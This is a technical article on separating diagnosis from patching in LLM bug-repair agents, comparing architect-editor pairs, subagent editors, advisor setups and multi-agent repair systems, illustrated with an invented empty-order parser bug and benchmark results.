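# Separating diagnosis and patching into planner and executor agents for bug repair

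## What does it mean to separate diagnosis from patching?

Automated program repair uses software to fix bugs in other software. Older repair systems filled in hand-written templates or searched through long lists of candidate changes. Newer ones rely on a large language model. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) classes any such system as a repair agent if it writes code patches for problems described in ordinary language. A model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools and runs it in a loop: the model requests a file or a command, the scaffold carries out the request, and the result is added to the model's context, the text it can see when it produces its next output. *SWE-agent* (2024) presents a scaffold that much later work builds on, with a file viewer,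 a file editor, a search system and a component that manages the context.

Fixing a bug takes a diagnosis and a patch. The diagnosis explains why the program fails. It identifies the faulty code, the condition that triggers the fault, and how the fault leads to the observed error. The patch is the change to the code. In many repair agents, one model does both in a single run. Other agents divide the work between a planner, which diagnoses the bug and decides what to change, and an executor, which edits the code. The handoff is the point where the planner passes its result to the executor, and the handoff record is what it passes, such as a text plan, a list of locations, or a failing test.

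A small invented bug shows the difference between diagnosis and patching. A shop's program stores each order as a line of text, and a function in `parser.py` turns that line into a list of items. `orders.py` and `basket.py` pass the list along unchanged, and `invoice.py` adds up the prices.

```python
# parser.py
def parse_items(text):
    if text == "":
        return                 # in Python this returns None
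    return text.split(",")

# invoice.py, three files further on
def total(items):
    return sum(PRICES[item] for item in items)
```

A user reports that an empty order crashes the invoice page with the message `'NoneType' object is not iterable`, when the page should show a total of 0. The full diagnosis is that `parse_items` returns `None` instead of an empty list when the order line is empty, code in two files passes the `None` along, and `total` then tries to loop over it.

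Correcting the cause takes one edit in `parser.py`: `return []`. The sum over an empty list is 0 and the page works. Another edit gives the same page, a guard at the top of `total`:

```python
    if items is None:
        return 0
```

The guard is a symptom patch, a change that blocks the reported error and leaves the root cause in place. Either edit passes a test that creates an empty order and checks the invoice. But the shop also has a `shipping.py`, which receives the same value and counts the items with `len`. It counts zero items after the parser edit but still crashes on every empty order after the guard.

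### The four phases of a repair

Several widely used scaffolds include much the same work plan in the model's instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the plan into navigation, reproduction, patch and validation. In navigation, the agent searches for and reads the files relevant to the report. Here it would probably start with `invoice.py`, because the error message points there. In reproduction, it writes a reproduction test that fails on the buggy code in the way the user described, such as a test that the invoice for an empty order totals 0. It then edits the program in the patch phase, and in validation it reruns that test and writes more. Real runs repeat some of these phases. In one run shown in the paper, the agent edited the faulty file, tried a more thorough test, edited the file again to handle corner cases and tested once more before submitting.

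Diagnosis is missing from the list. An agent has to do it during navigation and reproduction, but it can finish both phases, with a location in the code and a failing test, without knowing why the program fails. In the shop program, it can open `invoice.py`, confirm the crash and add the guard without checking where the `None` came from.

The phases are also less strictly separated in practice. Ceka and colleagues traced five agents across 500 repair tasks and found that SWE-agent and OpenHands, another open scaffold, wrote tests after the patch, while MASAI wrote them early. Because a model can depart from its plan, Liu and colleagues built a measure of plan compliance, which is how closely an agent's recorded actions match the plan it was given.

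### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest way to separate diagnosis from patching is to keep a single model in a single context and tell it to work in phases. The planner and executor are then the same model at different times, so no information is lost in a handoff. The executor still has the bug report, every file it opened, the error output and its earlier reasoning about `parse_items` in its context, but it may not use all of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a plan's influence may fade as the context fills with error messages, file contents and old reasoning, and a diagnosis made early in a long run presumably faces the same risk.

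A stricter division uses two model calls in sequence. Aider's *Separating code reasoning and editing* (2024) introduced this arrangement to Aider, an open-source coding tool that runs in a terminal. An "architect" model describes how to solve the problem in any format, and an "editor" model turns that description into correctly formatted changes to the source files. The editor receives the description and the files, but nothing the architect considered and left out of its answer. Because the editor produces a single response, it does not run the program or trace a value through other files first. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering*, use "workflow" for systems that enforce predefined steps, which can form a longer chain, such as localization, then repair, then validation.

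In a full role-split system, the planner and executor are separate agents, each with its own context, tools and loop. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, lets a main agent start helper agents called subagents. According to Anthropic's guide, a subagent normally begins with a fresh conversation. The main agent sends it a single prompt and receives only its final message, not the files it read or the commands it ran. The exception is a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far. An executor that starts fresh therefore can't see the planner's failing runs, the files it ruled out or the path it traced from `parser.py` to `invoice.py`, unless the prompt includes them. If the planner is also a subagent, its diagnosis has to be written out twice, first in its report to the main agent and then in the main agent's prompt to the executor, and details can be lost each time.

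An executor with its own search tools can at least inspect the code for itself, but some designs leave the executor almost no room to do so. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the thinking in a main agent and sends each edit to an editor subagent, which receives a file path and a plain-language instruction. If the instruction is to add a guard in `invoice.py`, the editor gets that file and has no indication that a parser exists.

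### Why divide it at all

The usual argument for separating diagnosis from patching is that it lets the agent writing the patch focus. Zhang and colleagues call the problem with a single context "context coupling". Debugging requires wide reading, and every snippet the agent reads stays in the context, relevant or not, while it writes an exact edit. There is old evidence that the extra text does harm. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave models the files that the real developers had edited, then the same files cut down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side. GPT-4 went from solving 1.3% of the problems to 3.4%, and Claude 2 from 4.8% to 5.9%. Those models are long obsolete, and the trimming also revealed where the fix belonged, so the gain mixes the effect of less clutter with that of a very large hint. A good planner would supply both, which makes the result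 relevant to the split, but it doesn't show how much the cleaner context helps by itself.

Separating the roles also lets a strong model handle the reasoning while a cheaper one writes the edits. Aider built its architect mode because OpenAI's o1 models reasoned well but often failed to produce edits in the required format. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing GPT-5-mini with the full GPT-5 as editor raised the share of solved tasks by only 0.4 percentage points, while the editor cost 5.8 times as much.

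The handoff between planner and executor also allows the plan to be reviewed, though the reviewer sees only what the planner wrote down. *The Architect/Editor Split*, a blog post by timetobuildbob, defends showing the architect's plan before the editor runs, because a person or a supervising program can then reject a bad plan before anything changes. Aider's *Add –auto-accept-architect feature* records a new switch that accepts the architect's edits automatically, which implies that otherwise someone has to accept them. Scaffolds can also enforce the pause by limiting the planner's tools. Anthropic's guide describes subagents that can only read and search, so a diagnosing agent cannot start patching on its own.

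That is the main worry about the whole arrangement. The boundary that keeps clutter out of the executor's context keeps out everything else too. Suppose the planner has traced the empty order all the way from `parser.py` to the crash, and then boils its findings down to one line for the executor:

> Handle None in the caller.

The line is correct that a `None` arrives and that handling it stops the crash. But it leaves out `parse_items`, the empty order that triggers the fault, and the two files in between. "Caller" is also ambiguous, since the function that calls the parser and the function that crashes are in different files. An executor that follows the instruction opens the file named in the error message, adds the guard, runs the reported test, sees it pass and stops. Although the planner had the right diagnosis and the executor did as instructed, the shop gets the symptom patch, and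 `shipping.py` still crashes.

The same careless line would matter much less in a single context, because the code of `parse_items` would still be there further up. A better record could still be short, such as "`parse_items` returns None for an empty line; make it return an empty list, since `shipping.py` uses the same value".

### What it means for a diagnosis to survive

When somebody claims that a handoff preserves the diagnosis, they may mean any of the following.

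1. The handoff record contains it. Anyone can check this by comparing what the planner found with the text that crossed.
2. The executor acts on it. The evidence is in the executor's log: whether it opened `parser.py` and edited `parse_items`.
3. The final patch corrects the cause. The evidence is in the code, and in whether related failures such as the one in `shipping.py` are gone.

An executor can receive a complete diagnosis and still write a bad patch. It might put a guard in `invoice.py` because the error message points there. Or it might edit the right function incorrectly. If it makes `parse_items` return a list containing one empty string, the invoice code looks up the price of an item with no name and crashes in a new way. An executor can also fix the bug without receiving the diagnosis, through luck or diligence. If it receives "handle None in the caller" and traces the `None`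 back to its source, it will fix the parser, but the system will have diagnosed the bug twice.

All this assumes the planner was right. If it had wrongly blamed `basket.py`, even a perfect handoff would pass the mistake to the executor, which might then do better by ignoring the record than by following it.

### How benchmarks score a patch

Most published results on repair agents report a resolve rate, the share of benchmark issues for which the patch passes all the required tests. The standard benchmark is SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues built from 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, the agent gets the issue text and the code as it stood before the developers' fix, but never sees the tests. The scoring program applies the agent's patch and runs two groups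 of tests. Fail-to-pass tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, while pass-to-pass tests passed both times and so catch new damage. One failed test fails the whole attempt, so partial fixes earn nothing, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) stresses. Three related benchmarks use the same rule for passing. SWE-bench Lite is cheaper to run and has 300 tasks that are more self-contained, with an emphasis on functional bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that remained after professional developers screened out vague descriptions and tests that reject valid fixes. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, with developers' fixes that average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. It also adds written requirements and, where relevant, the function and class names that the tests expect.

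Li and colleagues write that rule as a formula. Each task *i* gets a result *r*ᵢ, which is 1 if the patched code passes the tests and 0 if it does not, and the resolve rate over *N* tasks is (*r*₁ + … + *r*_N) / *N*. The calculation uses only the agent's patch, not the handoff record or the executor's actions, so the resolve rate doesn't show whether the diagnosis reached the executor or whether the executor used it.

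It comes closer to measuring whether the patch corrects the cause, but only for behavior the tests cover. If the shop's developers tested only the invoice for an empty order, the guard in `total` would score 1, the same as the proper fix. If they also tested that `parse_items` returns an empty list, the guard would score 0. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used newly generated tests to compare passing patches with the developers' fixes, and on average 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. Some of those patches may still be correct, so the figure doesn't measure how many fix only the symptom. But Ceka and colleagues did find patches that passed the tests without solving the root cause, and found that such patches are harder to produce when an issue has more fail-to-pass tests.

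A change in the resolve rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. If a system's score rises after it splits planner from executor, the executor may have received a better diagnosis, or its edits may have stopped failing on format, which was the problem Aider's developers set out to solve. If the score stays flat, the executor may be redoing the investigation. Some of the tasks are feature requests with no bug to diagnose. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro gives the agent so much detail at the start that the benchmark largely tests whether it can implement a given repair. To find out what happened to the diagnosis, researchers need the handoff record and the executor's log as well as the patch.

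## How do architect-and-editor model pairs work, and what do they gain?

Aider's architect mode, introduced in September 2024, is the simplest version of the planner-executor split. Its original purpose was to work around the badly formatted edits that OpenAI's o1 models produced, and had little to do with diagnosis.

In Aider's normal mode, a model gets one prompt and has to answer with both a solution and a set of edits. Aider is an ordinary program, so it can only apply edits that follow a fixed text format. In the "diff" format, the model quotes the lines it wants to replace and then gives the new ones. For the shop's parser, a simplified version would look like this:

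```
file: parser.py
find:
    if text == "":
        return                 # in Python this returns None
replace with:
    if text == "":
        return []
```

The quoted lines must match the file exactly. If the model drops one space before the comment, the edit fails even though the fix is correct. In the "whole" format, the model writes a complete new copy of every file it changes, so nothing has to match. This takes much longer, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it is error-prone on long files.

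In architect mode, only the editor uses these formats. For the shop, the architect might write "`parse_items` returns None for an empty line; return an empty list instead", and the editor would turn that into an edit in "diff" or "whole" format for Aider to apply. The architect therefore doesn't have to match spaces, and little of the problem is left for the editor to solve. According to Aider, one model has to "split its attention" between these two tasks in normal mode.

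### Aider's results, counted in exercises

Aider tested the pairs on 133 small Python exercises from Exercism, a programming practice site. The model completes each exercise by editing source files, with no bug report or failure to trace. The scores therefore measure how well a pair turns a solution into working code, but not how well one model passes a diagnosis to the other.

The o1-preview model scored 85.0% (113 exercises) with either o1-mini or DeepSeek as its editor, a record for the benchmark at the time. Alone, it had scored 79.7% (106 exercises). But the 85.0% pairs used the "whole" edit format, while the baseline used "diff". With "diff" throughout, o1-preview and its editors scored 80.5% to 82.7% (107 to 110 exercises), which reduces the gain from seven exercises to between one and four. A gain that small is hard to tell from luck, since the standard error is about 4.6 exercises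 if each exercise is treated as an independent trial with an 80% chance of success.

Luck is a weaker explanation for the table as a whole, because each of the 15 pairings Aider published beat its architect's solo score. The second step seems to help, and the obvious explanation is that it repairs broken formatting.

Aider's *Code editing leaderboard* also records how often each model kept to the edit format when it worked alone, which helps test whether repaired formatting explains the gain. If it does, the models that broke the format most should gain most from an editor. The counts below are the published percentages converted to the nearest whole number of exercises, and the comparison includes only runs that used the same format.

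| Architect and edit format | Solved alone | Format broken when alone | Solved in best pair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, "diff" | 106 | 9 | 110 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet as editor) | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "diff" | 103 | 1 | 107 (itself as editor) | 4 |
| GPT-4o, "diff" | 95 | 2 | 100 (itself as editor) | 5 |
| o1-mini, "diff" | 81 | 0 | 94 (GPT-4o as editor) | 13 |
| o1-mini, "whole" | 94 | 13 | 95 (DeepSeek as editor) | 1 |
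| GPT-4o-mini, "whole" | 74 | 0 | 80 (itself as editor) | 6 |

Broken edits could account for the o1-preview result that prompted the architect-and-editor design, but they can't account for the other models' gains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the edit format in only one exercise, yet it solved four more with the design. GPT-4o-mini never broke the format and solved six more. o1-mini solved 13 more in the format it always got right and one more in the format it often got wrong, the reverse of what we would expect if broken edits were the cause.

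The results for models that served as their own editors are the most informative, because pairing GPT-4o with itself adds no new knowledge, so the gain has to come from the procedure. A strict format may make a model reason worse even when the model follows it, which would fit o1-mini's poor solo score in the "diff" format. Alternatively, the model may benefit from working on the problem twice, first in prose and then in code with that prose as input. GPT-4o-mini used the undemanding "whole" format both alone and as its own editor and still improved, which favors the second explanation. A fair test would give the single model an extra step of the same length.

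### Why the editor needs a baseline too

An architect-editor pair can score far higher than its architect alone but only slightly higher than its editor alone. Aider's *QwQ is a code architect, not an editor* (2024) reports on QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba that could not reliably follow even the simplest edit format. QwQ scored 42.1% alone and 73.6% with Qwen 2.5 Coder as its editor, a gain of about 42 exercises. But Qwen 2.5 Coder alone scored 71.4%, so adding QwQ solved only about three more exercises, and every request had to wait for QwQ to finish its reasoning.

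Other editors did worse with QwQ than without it. Claude 3.5 Haiku solved about 100 exercises alone and 95 with QwQ as its architect. DeepSeek V2.5 fell from 96 to 90. The solo runs used the "diff" edit format and the pairs used "whole", so the comparison isn't exact, but a format that helped other models is unlikely to have caused the drop. More likely, the editors followed bad descriptions of problems they could have solved themselves. An editor that relies on the planner's description can inherit its mistakes, and this seems to have happened here on exercises that fit in a few files.

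Newer models working alone soon came close to the record. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet version dated October 22, 2024, less than a month after Aider's announcement, solved 112 exercises, one fewer than the best pair. The finished o1 also solved 112, and it broke the format in one exercise, compared with nine for o1-preview. Aider has since replaced the benchmark with a harder one.

### SWE-Edit: the same idea on whole repositories

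Most of what makes a real bug hard is finding where the fix belongs, and small exercises leave this out. SWE-Edit, built mainly at Microsoft, applied the architect-and-editor split to the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. Its editor subagent chooses for each edit whether to replace a few lines or rewrite the whole file. The main agent also has a viewer subagent, which takes a file path and a question, such as where the file computes an invoice total, and picks out the relevant lines.

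Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main agent and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for both helpers. The baseline was GPT-5 alone with a standard file tool. They added the helpers separately and together, and ran each version three times.

| Version | Issues resolved | Cost of one run | Edits without a format error | File views per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 69.9% | $243.70 | 93.4% | 5.78 |
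| With viewer | 70.3% | $225.00 | 94.3% | 4.26 |
| With editor | 71.3% | $268.30 | 96.1% | 7.78 |
| With both | 72.0% | $200.10 | 96.9% | 7.49 |

The full system resolved about ten more issues per run than GPT-5 alone. This gain is probably real for this model on these tasks, because the baseline's score had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points over its three runs and the full system scored the same every time. The viewer's 0.4-point gain is weak evidence by itself, since that version's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

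Adding the editor alone made the system more expensive, though the editor's own calls cost only $5.28 a run. The main agent also began to read more, going from 5.78 file views per issue to 7.78. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent that writes its edits as plain-language instructions gathers more context before committing to a plan. If so, the split may improve the diagnosis as well as the edit, though the experiment didn't measure diagnosis. The viewer made the extra reading cheap, because a smaller model read the files and passed on an average of only 39.7% of their content. Adding the editor to a version that already had the viewer lowered the cost from $225.00 to $200.10, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to fewer retries of badly formatted edits.

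The viewer also creates a handoff in the other direction. In a side test on 50 edits, it kept 93.8% of the lines that the developers' change showed to be relevant. That is a good score for editing, but a diagnosis also depends on lines that nobody changes. In the shop program, the loop that crashes in `invoice.py` needs no edit, so a viewer could omit it without lowering its score on this test.

SWE-Edit is still weak evidence that a planner can pass a diagnosis to an executor, because its main agent only needs to pass on the edit. According to the tool's description, the main agent should name the function and the exact change, and "fix the bug" is a poor instruction. An instruction like "in `parse_items`, return an empty list for empty text" gives the location and the change without explaining the bug. The main agent keeps that explanation, sees the modified lines afterward and can run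 the tests. Aider's architect, by contrast, is finished once it has written its description for the editor.

### Format errors and faulty reasoning

GPT-5 alone made 2.86 edits per issue, and 6.6% of them had format errors, or roughly 94 failed edits in a run of 500 issues. With both helpers, the same calculation gives about 37. SWE-Edit therefore removed nearly 60 failed edits per run and resolved about ten more issues. Even if better formatting accounted for all ten, most of the failed edits had only made the agent retry.

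The gap is wider for models that format badly. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three models from Chinese developers as the main agent, on 100 issues with two runs each.

| Main agent | Edits without a format error | Gain | Issues resolved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 75.6% → 93.9% | 18.3 points | 56.7% → 59.4% | 2.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.0% → 94.8% | 12.8 points | 58.8% → 62.9% | 4.1 points |
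| GLM-4.7 | 79.6% → 95.9% | 16.3 points | 63.3% → 64.9% | 1.6 points |

On 100 issues, these gains amount to two, three or four bugs, so the differences between the three models mean little. The averages presumably leave some results out, because two complete runs over 100 issues would average to a whole or half percentage, and these figures don't. Kimi K2's edit formatting improved about five times as much as GPT-5's, but its resolve rate rose by nearly the same amount as GPT-5's.

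Zhang and colleagues also tested a weaker editor. They kept GPT-5 as the main agent but replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The share of edits that failed rose from 3.1% to nearly a third. The main agent mostly made up for these failures by taking extra steps, and its cost rose from $179.60 to $231.70. The resolve rate fell from 72.0% to 68.5%, slightly below GPT-5 working alone. After Qwen3-8B was trained to choose between the two edit formats, 81.1% of its edits succeeded and the resolve rate rose to 69.9%.

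An agent can easily recover from a format error, because the tool rejects the edit and leaves the file unchanged, so the agent can try again. A wrong diagnosis produces an edit that applies without error. The guard in `invoice.py` is valid Python and passes the reported test, so the agent gets no signal to go back. With GLM-4.7 as the main model and both helpers in place, 95.9% of edits were well formed, but more than a third of the issues still failed, and a better editor can do very little about those.

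### A strong planner and a cheap executor

The other reason for pairing models is to save money, by having a strong, expensive model plan the fix and a cheaper one write the edits. Judging such a pair takes at least three scores, for the cheap model alone, the strong model alone, and the two together. The comparison with the strong model matters because the alternative to pairing is to have that model write the edits too. Many published tests compare the pair only with the cheap model, which it is almost certain to beat.

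*ORACLE-SWE* (2026) includes validation tests in which a strong model gathers one kind of information about a bug, such as how to reproduce it, and a weaker model then attempts the repair. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gathered reproduction information for GPT-5, success on SWE-bench-Live, a version of the benchmark with newer issues, was 24 points higher than with GPT-5 alone. But Sonnet's stage averaged 36.4 steps and $0.78 per task, compared with 24.0 steps and $0.47 for GPT-5's repair. Sonnet's stage was also the more expensive one for each of the other four kinds of information. After 36 steps and a working reproduction, Sonnet might well have fixed the bug itself for little more money, and a comparison with GPT-5 alone can't rule that out.

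Anthropic sells an arrangement that turns the usual roles around. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the cheaper model runs the whole task and asks a stronger one for guidance when it gets stuck. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the current documentation, describes the exchange:

1. The executor calls the advisor like any other tool, but with an empty message.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the entire transcript, including every tool call and result.
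3. The advisor, which has no tools, writes a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long.
4. Only that advice goes back. The executor continues with it, and still has everything it had read before.

This preserves much of the information that a summary would lose. The advisor sees the raw evidence, and the executor doesn't start from a blank context. Suppose the executor has opened `invoice.py`, confirmed the crash and asked for advice. The advisor can see that the `None` came from somewhere else. But it can't open `parser.py` itself, so if the executor hasn't opened that file, the advisor can only tell the executor to look there.

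The timing of advice therefore matters, and Anthropic recommends that the executor first ask for it after a few exploratory reads and before any edit, then on hard tasks ask again once the test results are in. In its tests, scores were 3 to 4 points lower when a reminder pushed executors to ask on their second turn in tasks where they would otherwise have waited until the seventh turn or later. Advice given before the evidence is in can take the place of better advice later. The suggested instructions for executors also include a warning that applies directly to the shop bug. If the executor's own test passes, that doesn't prove the advice wrong, because the test may not check what the advice is about.

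The handoff is harder to study when the newest Opus model is the advisor, because the advice comes back encrypted. The executor can read it but the developer can't, so the handoff is missing from the developer's log.

The measured gains are modest. With Opus 4.6 as its advisor, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual than Sonnet alone, or about eight more of 300 problems, averaged over five trials. Cost per task fell by 11.9%. A gain over Sonnet can't establish the near Opus-level intelligence that Anthropic describes in its announcement. Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, while the advised Sonnet had thinking turned off and was given special instructions, so some of the saving may come from turning off thinking. Anthropic recommends that developers test Sonnet alone, Opus alone and the pair.

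A later test does include the strong model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports Anthropic's figures for SWE-bench Pro, where Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor reached about 92% of Fable 5's own score at 63% of the cost. Fable 5 gave advice about once per task. On these figures, the pair is cheaper than Fable 5 alone but fixes fewer bugs. If Fable 5 alone fixed 100 bugs for $100, the pair would fix 92 for $63, which is 32% less per fixed bug. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much the eight unfixed bugs would cost the program's owner.

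In the more familiar order, the strong model plans first and hands the work to cheaper ones. The same report says this arrangement achieved 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost on BrowseComp, a test of web research. That figure shouldn't be applied to bug repair, because searches for separate facts are easier to divide up than a bug whose cause is three files away from its symptom.

Even a comparison with the strong model alone can make the pair look better than it is if the strong model runs wastefully. Martin (2026) writes in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* that many applications can cut costs without losing performance by reusing cached text, cleaning up old instructions and setting the model's effort to suit the task. A team that wants to cut its bill by a third should try these changes on a single model before adding a second.

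### Do current models still need a separate editor?

The leading models don't need a separate editor to produce valid edits. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in mini-swe-agent, a scaffold that provides only a command line and no dedicated editing tool, and the model resolved 168 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. The same model resolved 172 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. Neither setup was an architect-and-editor pair, so the test can't exclude a gain of a point or two from adding one, but the results make it hard to believe that edit syntax is still what limits such a model.

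Commercial practice also supports this. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* says that Claude Code is built on the same two tools that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used in late 2024, a command line and a text editor, and urges developers to ask what they can remove from a scaffold as models improve.

The three other main agents in the SWE-Edit tests were weaker, and got between 18% and 24% of their edits wrong when they worked alone. Adding a separate editor eliminated most of these errors but resolved few additional bugs. Planning also helped a smaller model more than a larger one. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), adding planning to the scaffold raised the success rate of Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 by 11.6 points on SWE-bench. For the 550-billion-parameter version, it lowered the cost but also slightly lowered the success rate. According to Anthropic's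 documentation, an advisor also helps less as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's.

For a strong model, the remaining benefits are mostly lower cost and less irrelevant context. SWE-Edit still slightly improved GPT-5's results and cut its cost by 17.9%, but GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the saving depended on the viewer. A team using a current model has more reason to keep irrelevant files out of the model's context than to add a separate editor.

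## How do multi-agent repair systems divide reproduction, root-cause analysis and editing?

In an architect-and-editor pair, the planner only has to describe a solution. Systems with more agents also divide up the earlier work of running the program to see it fail, finding the faulty code and explaining the failure. Nearly all of them have one agent that searches the code and another that edits it, but far fewer have one that reproduces the bug. Of the five systems described here, only HyperAgent does. MAGIS and iSWE diagnose the bug from its description and the source code, without running the program. Multi²Fixer and CT-Repair start from failing tests that come with their benchmarks.

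### Two designs from 2024

MAGIS and HyperAgent are history as far as their scores go, but they show two quite different ways to organize a team.

In *MAGIS*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) modeled their system on a software company. A Repository Custodian ranks files by how well their words match the issue, then uses a language model to discard the irrelevant ones. A Manager writes one task for each remaining file and creates a Developer agent to carry it out. In a "kick-off meeting", the Manager and Developers take turns discussing whether the tasks make sense and which ones have to wait for others. Each Developer then picks the lines to replace in its file and writes new ones. A Quality Assurance Engineer reviews the change and returns it with comments until it approves or the attempts run out.

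The handoff record in this design is the task description. A Developer can read its whole file. It can also question the Manager in the meeting before editing, which none of the other four designs allows. But in the published algorithm, the editing and review steps rely on the task and don't take the original issue as input. If the Manager's task for the shop program were "make `total` handle None", the QA Engineer would have good reason to approve the guard in `invoice.py`, because it satisfies that task.

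Tao and colleagues tested MAGIS with GPT-4 on 574 issues, a quarter of SWE-bench, and told it which files needed changes. MAGIS resolved 80 issues, and GPT-4 alone had resolved 10. Without the QA Engineer, the agent that reviews the Developer's changes, MAGIS resolved 61. Both MAGIS results relied on "hints", comments that people had posted before the fix was written. Without hints, MAGIS resolved 59 issues with the QA Engineer and 50 without it. Adding the QA Engineer therefore resolved 19 more issues with hints and 9 more without, though some of that gain may come from letting the Developer try again. In one case, a Developer changed a clustering function so that it ran once instead of several times. The QA Engineer objected that a single run could give worse results, and the revised patch passed.

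The experiment removes only the QA Engineer, so it doesn't show what the Custodian or the Manager contributes. Tao and colleagues did have GPT-4 rate, on a five-point scale, how well the Manager's task descriptions matched the real developers' fixes. Most scored 3 or higher, and MAGIS resolved more of the issues whose descriptions scored 4 or 5. However, a description can match the fix without explaining the bug.

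*HyperAgent* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) assigns the reasoning to a central Planner, which has three kinds of helper. A Navigator searches the code, an Editor changes it, and an Executor reproduces the bug and tests the patch but doesn't write it.

Each message from the Planner has a Context field for background and reasons, and a Request field for instructions. The Context field can hold a diagnosis, but the format doesn't require one. The Editor can also search the code and open files to check what the Planner has told it. The Planner is less able to check what its helpers report, because a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, condenses each helper's log before the Planner reads it. In the shop program, if the summary of the crash kept the error message but left out the empty order, the Planner would have to ask again to find the condition that triggers the bug.

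HyperAgent's best configuration resolved 33.0% of SWE-bench Verified at $1.82 per issue. Agentless, a fixed sequence of steps with no agents, resolved 33.2% with GPT-4o at $0.34.

### One agent to locate, one to edit

*Resolving Java Code Repository Issues with iSWE Agent* (2026) describes a simpler split, in which a localization agent finds the code to change and an editing agent changes it. The localization agent has seven read-only tools for looking up information such as methods, class relationships and callers. It hands off a structured list of locations with a proposed edit for each, plus its final "thought" about what is wrong. An ordinary program then fills in missing details and removes contradictions.

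The paper's example is a bug in Apache RocketMQ, a messaging system. Two threads can each find that a counter doesn't exist and create one, so the second counter replaces the first and some counts are lost. The user's report named only one faulty class, but the localization agent found the same fault in another. It recorded a race condition as the cause in a short handoff record and proposed a safer operation for both classes. The editing agent then changed both.

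The editing agent receives the issue, the thought, the proposed edits and the text of the chosen methods, with comments marking where to edit. Its only tool submits an edit, checks it for format errors and then simple coding errors, and finally compiles the project. The agent finishes once the edit passes. It can't search for more code or send a question back, and iSWE never runs a test to check whether the bug is fixed.

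iSWE can also handle other languages in a more generic way, so the shop bug can serve as an example. A good record, slightly simplified, would look like this:

```
thought: "parse_items returns None for an empty line,
          and total later tries to loop over it."
file: parser.py
scope: parse_items
proposed_edit: "Return an empty list instead of None."
```

With this record, the editing agent would see the user's report and the body of `parse_items`. It wouldn't see `invoice.py` or the two files in between, and it wouldn't need them. Now suppose the localization agent had stopped at the crash:

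```
thought: "total fails because items is None for an empty order."
file: invoice.py
scope: total
proposed_edit: "Return 0 when items is None."
```

Everything in this thought is true, but the editing agent would see only `total`. Even if it suspected that the `None` came from somewhere else, it couldn't open `parser.py`. The guard is valid code, so it would pass the checks and become the final patch.

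iSWE's results show how much depends on the localization agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, iSWE resolved 43 of 128 Java issues in Multi-SWE-bench. Localization took 31.5 turns per issue on average and editing took 1.7, so about 95% of the cost went on finding the code. The paper also compares the locations in the handoff record with those in the final patch. The record named 63% of the files that the real developers had changed, and the patch touched 62%. The editing agent can't recover the missing files, but it does correct some choices on a smaller scale. The share of the right functions and classes rose from 36% in the record to 44% in the patch.

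Weaker models lost more of the right files at the handoff. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in both roles, the share fell from 58% to 44%. Some of those runs may have produced no usable patch, which would lower the figure even if the editing agent did not ignore the record.

The editing model matters too. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing the localization and Gemini 2.5 Pro the editing, iSWE resolved about 38 issues, five fewer than with Sonnet in both roles, though this is a small difference for what seems to be one run of each. A more useful test would keep both models fixed and remove part of the record. iSWE has settings that leave out the thought or the proposed edit, but *Resolving Java Code Repository Issues with iSWE Agent* reports no results for them.

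The paper lists results for two single-agent systems, adapted from SWE-agent and OpenHands. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they resolved 30 and 28 of the 128 issues, at $3.72 and $2.59 per issue. iSWE resolved 32 with the same model, at $1.21 per issue. Its lead is small, and it also had its own Java tools, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of separating diagnosis from patching.

The same paper mentions InfCode, a system that alternates between an agent that writes tests and one that writes patches. InfCode resolved 50 of the 128 issues with GPT-5.2, at $4.78 per issue compared with iSWE's $1.86. Because the two systems use different models, the comparison doesn't show how much the test-writing agent helps.

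### A bug report for several editing agents

*Multi²Fixer* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) deals with bugs that need changes in several places, known as hunks. Its BugAnalyzer agent explores the project with up to 20 tool calls and writes a report with the root cause, the relevant code and a preliminary fix. The editing agents receive this report along with some of the original evidence: the faulty hunks, the code around them, the failing tests and the first five lines of each error report.

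A Coordinator decides which hunk to repair next. Three Proposer agents each write a candidate edit for it, and the Coordinator selects one. Hu and colleagues chose this arrangement because models can be better at recognizing a correct patch than at writing one. GPT-3.5 failed five times to fix one bug, but it picked the developers' patch when they mixed it in with the failed attempts.

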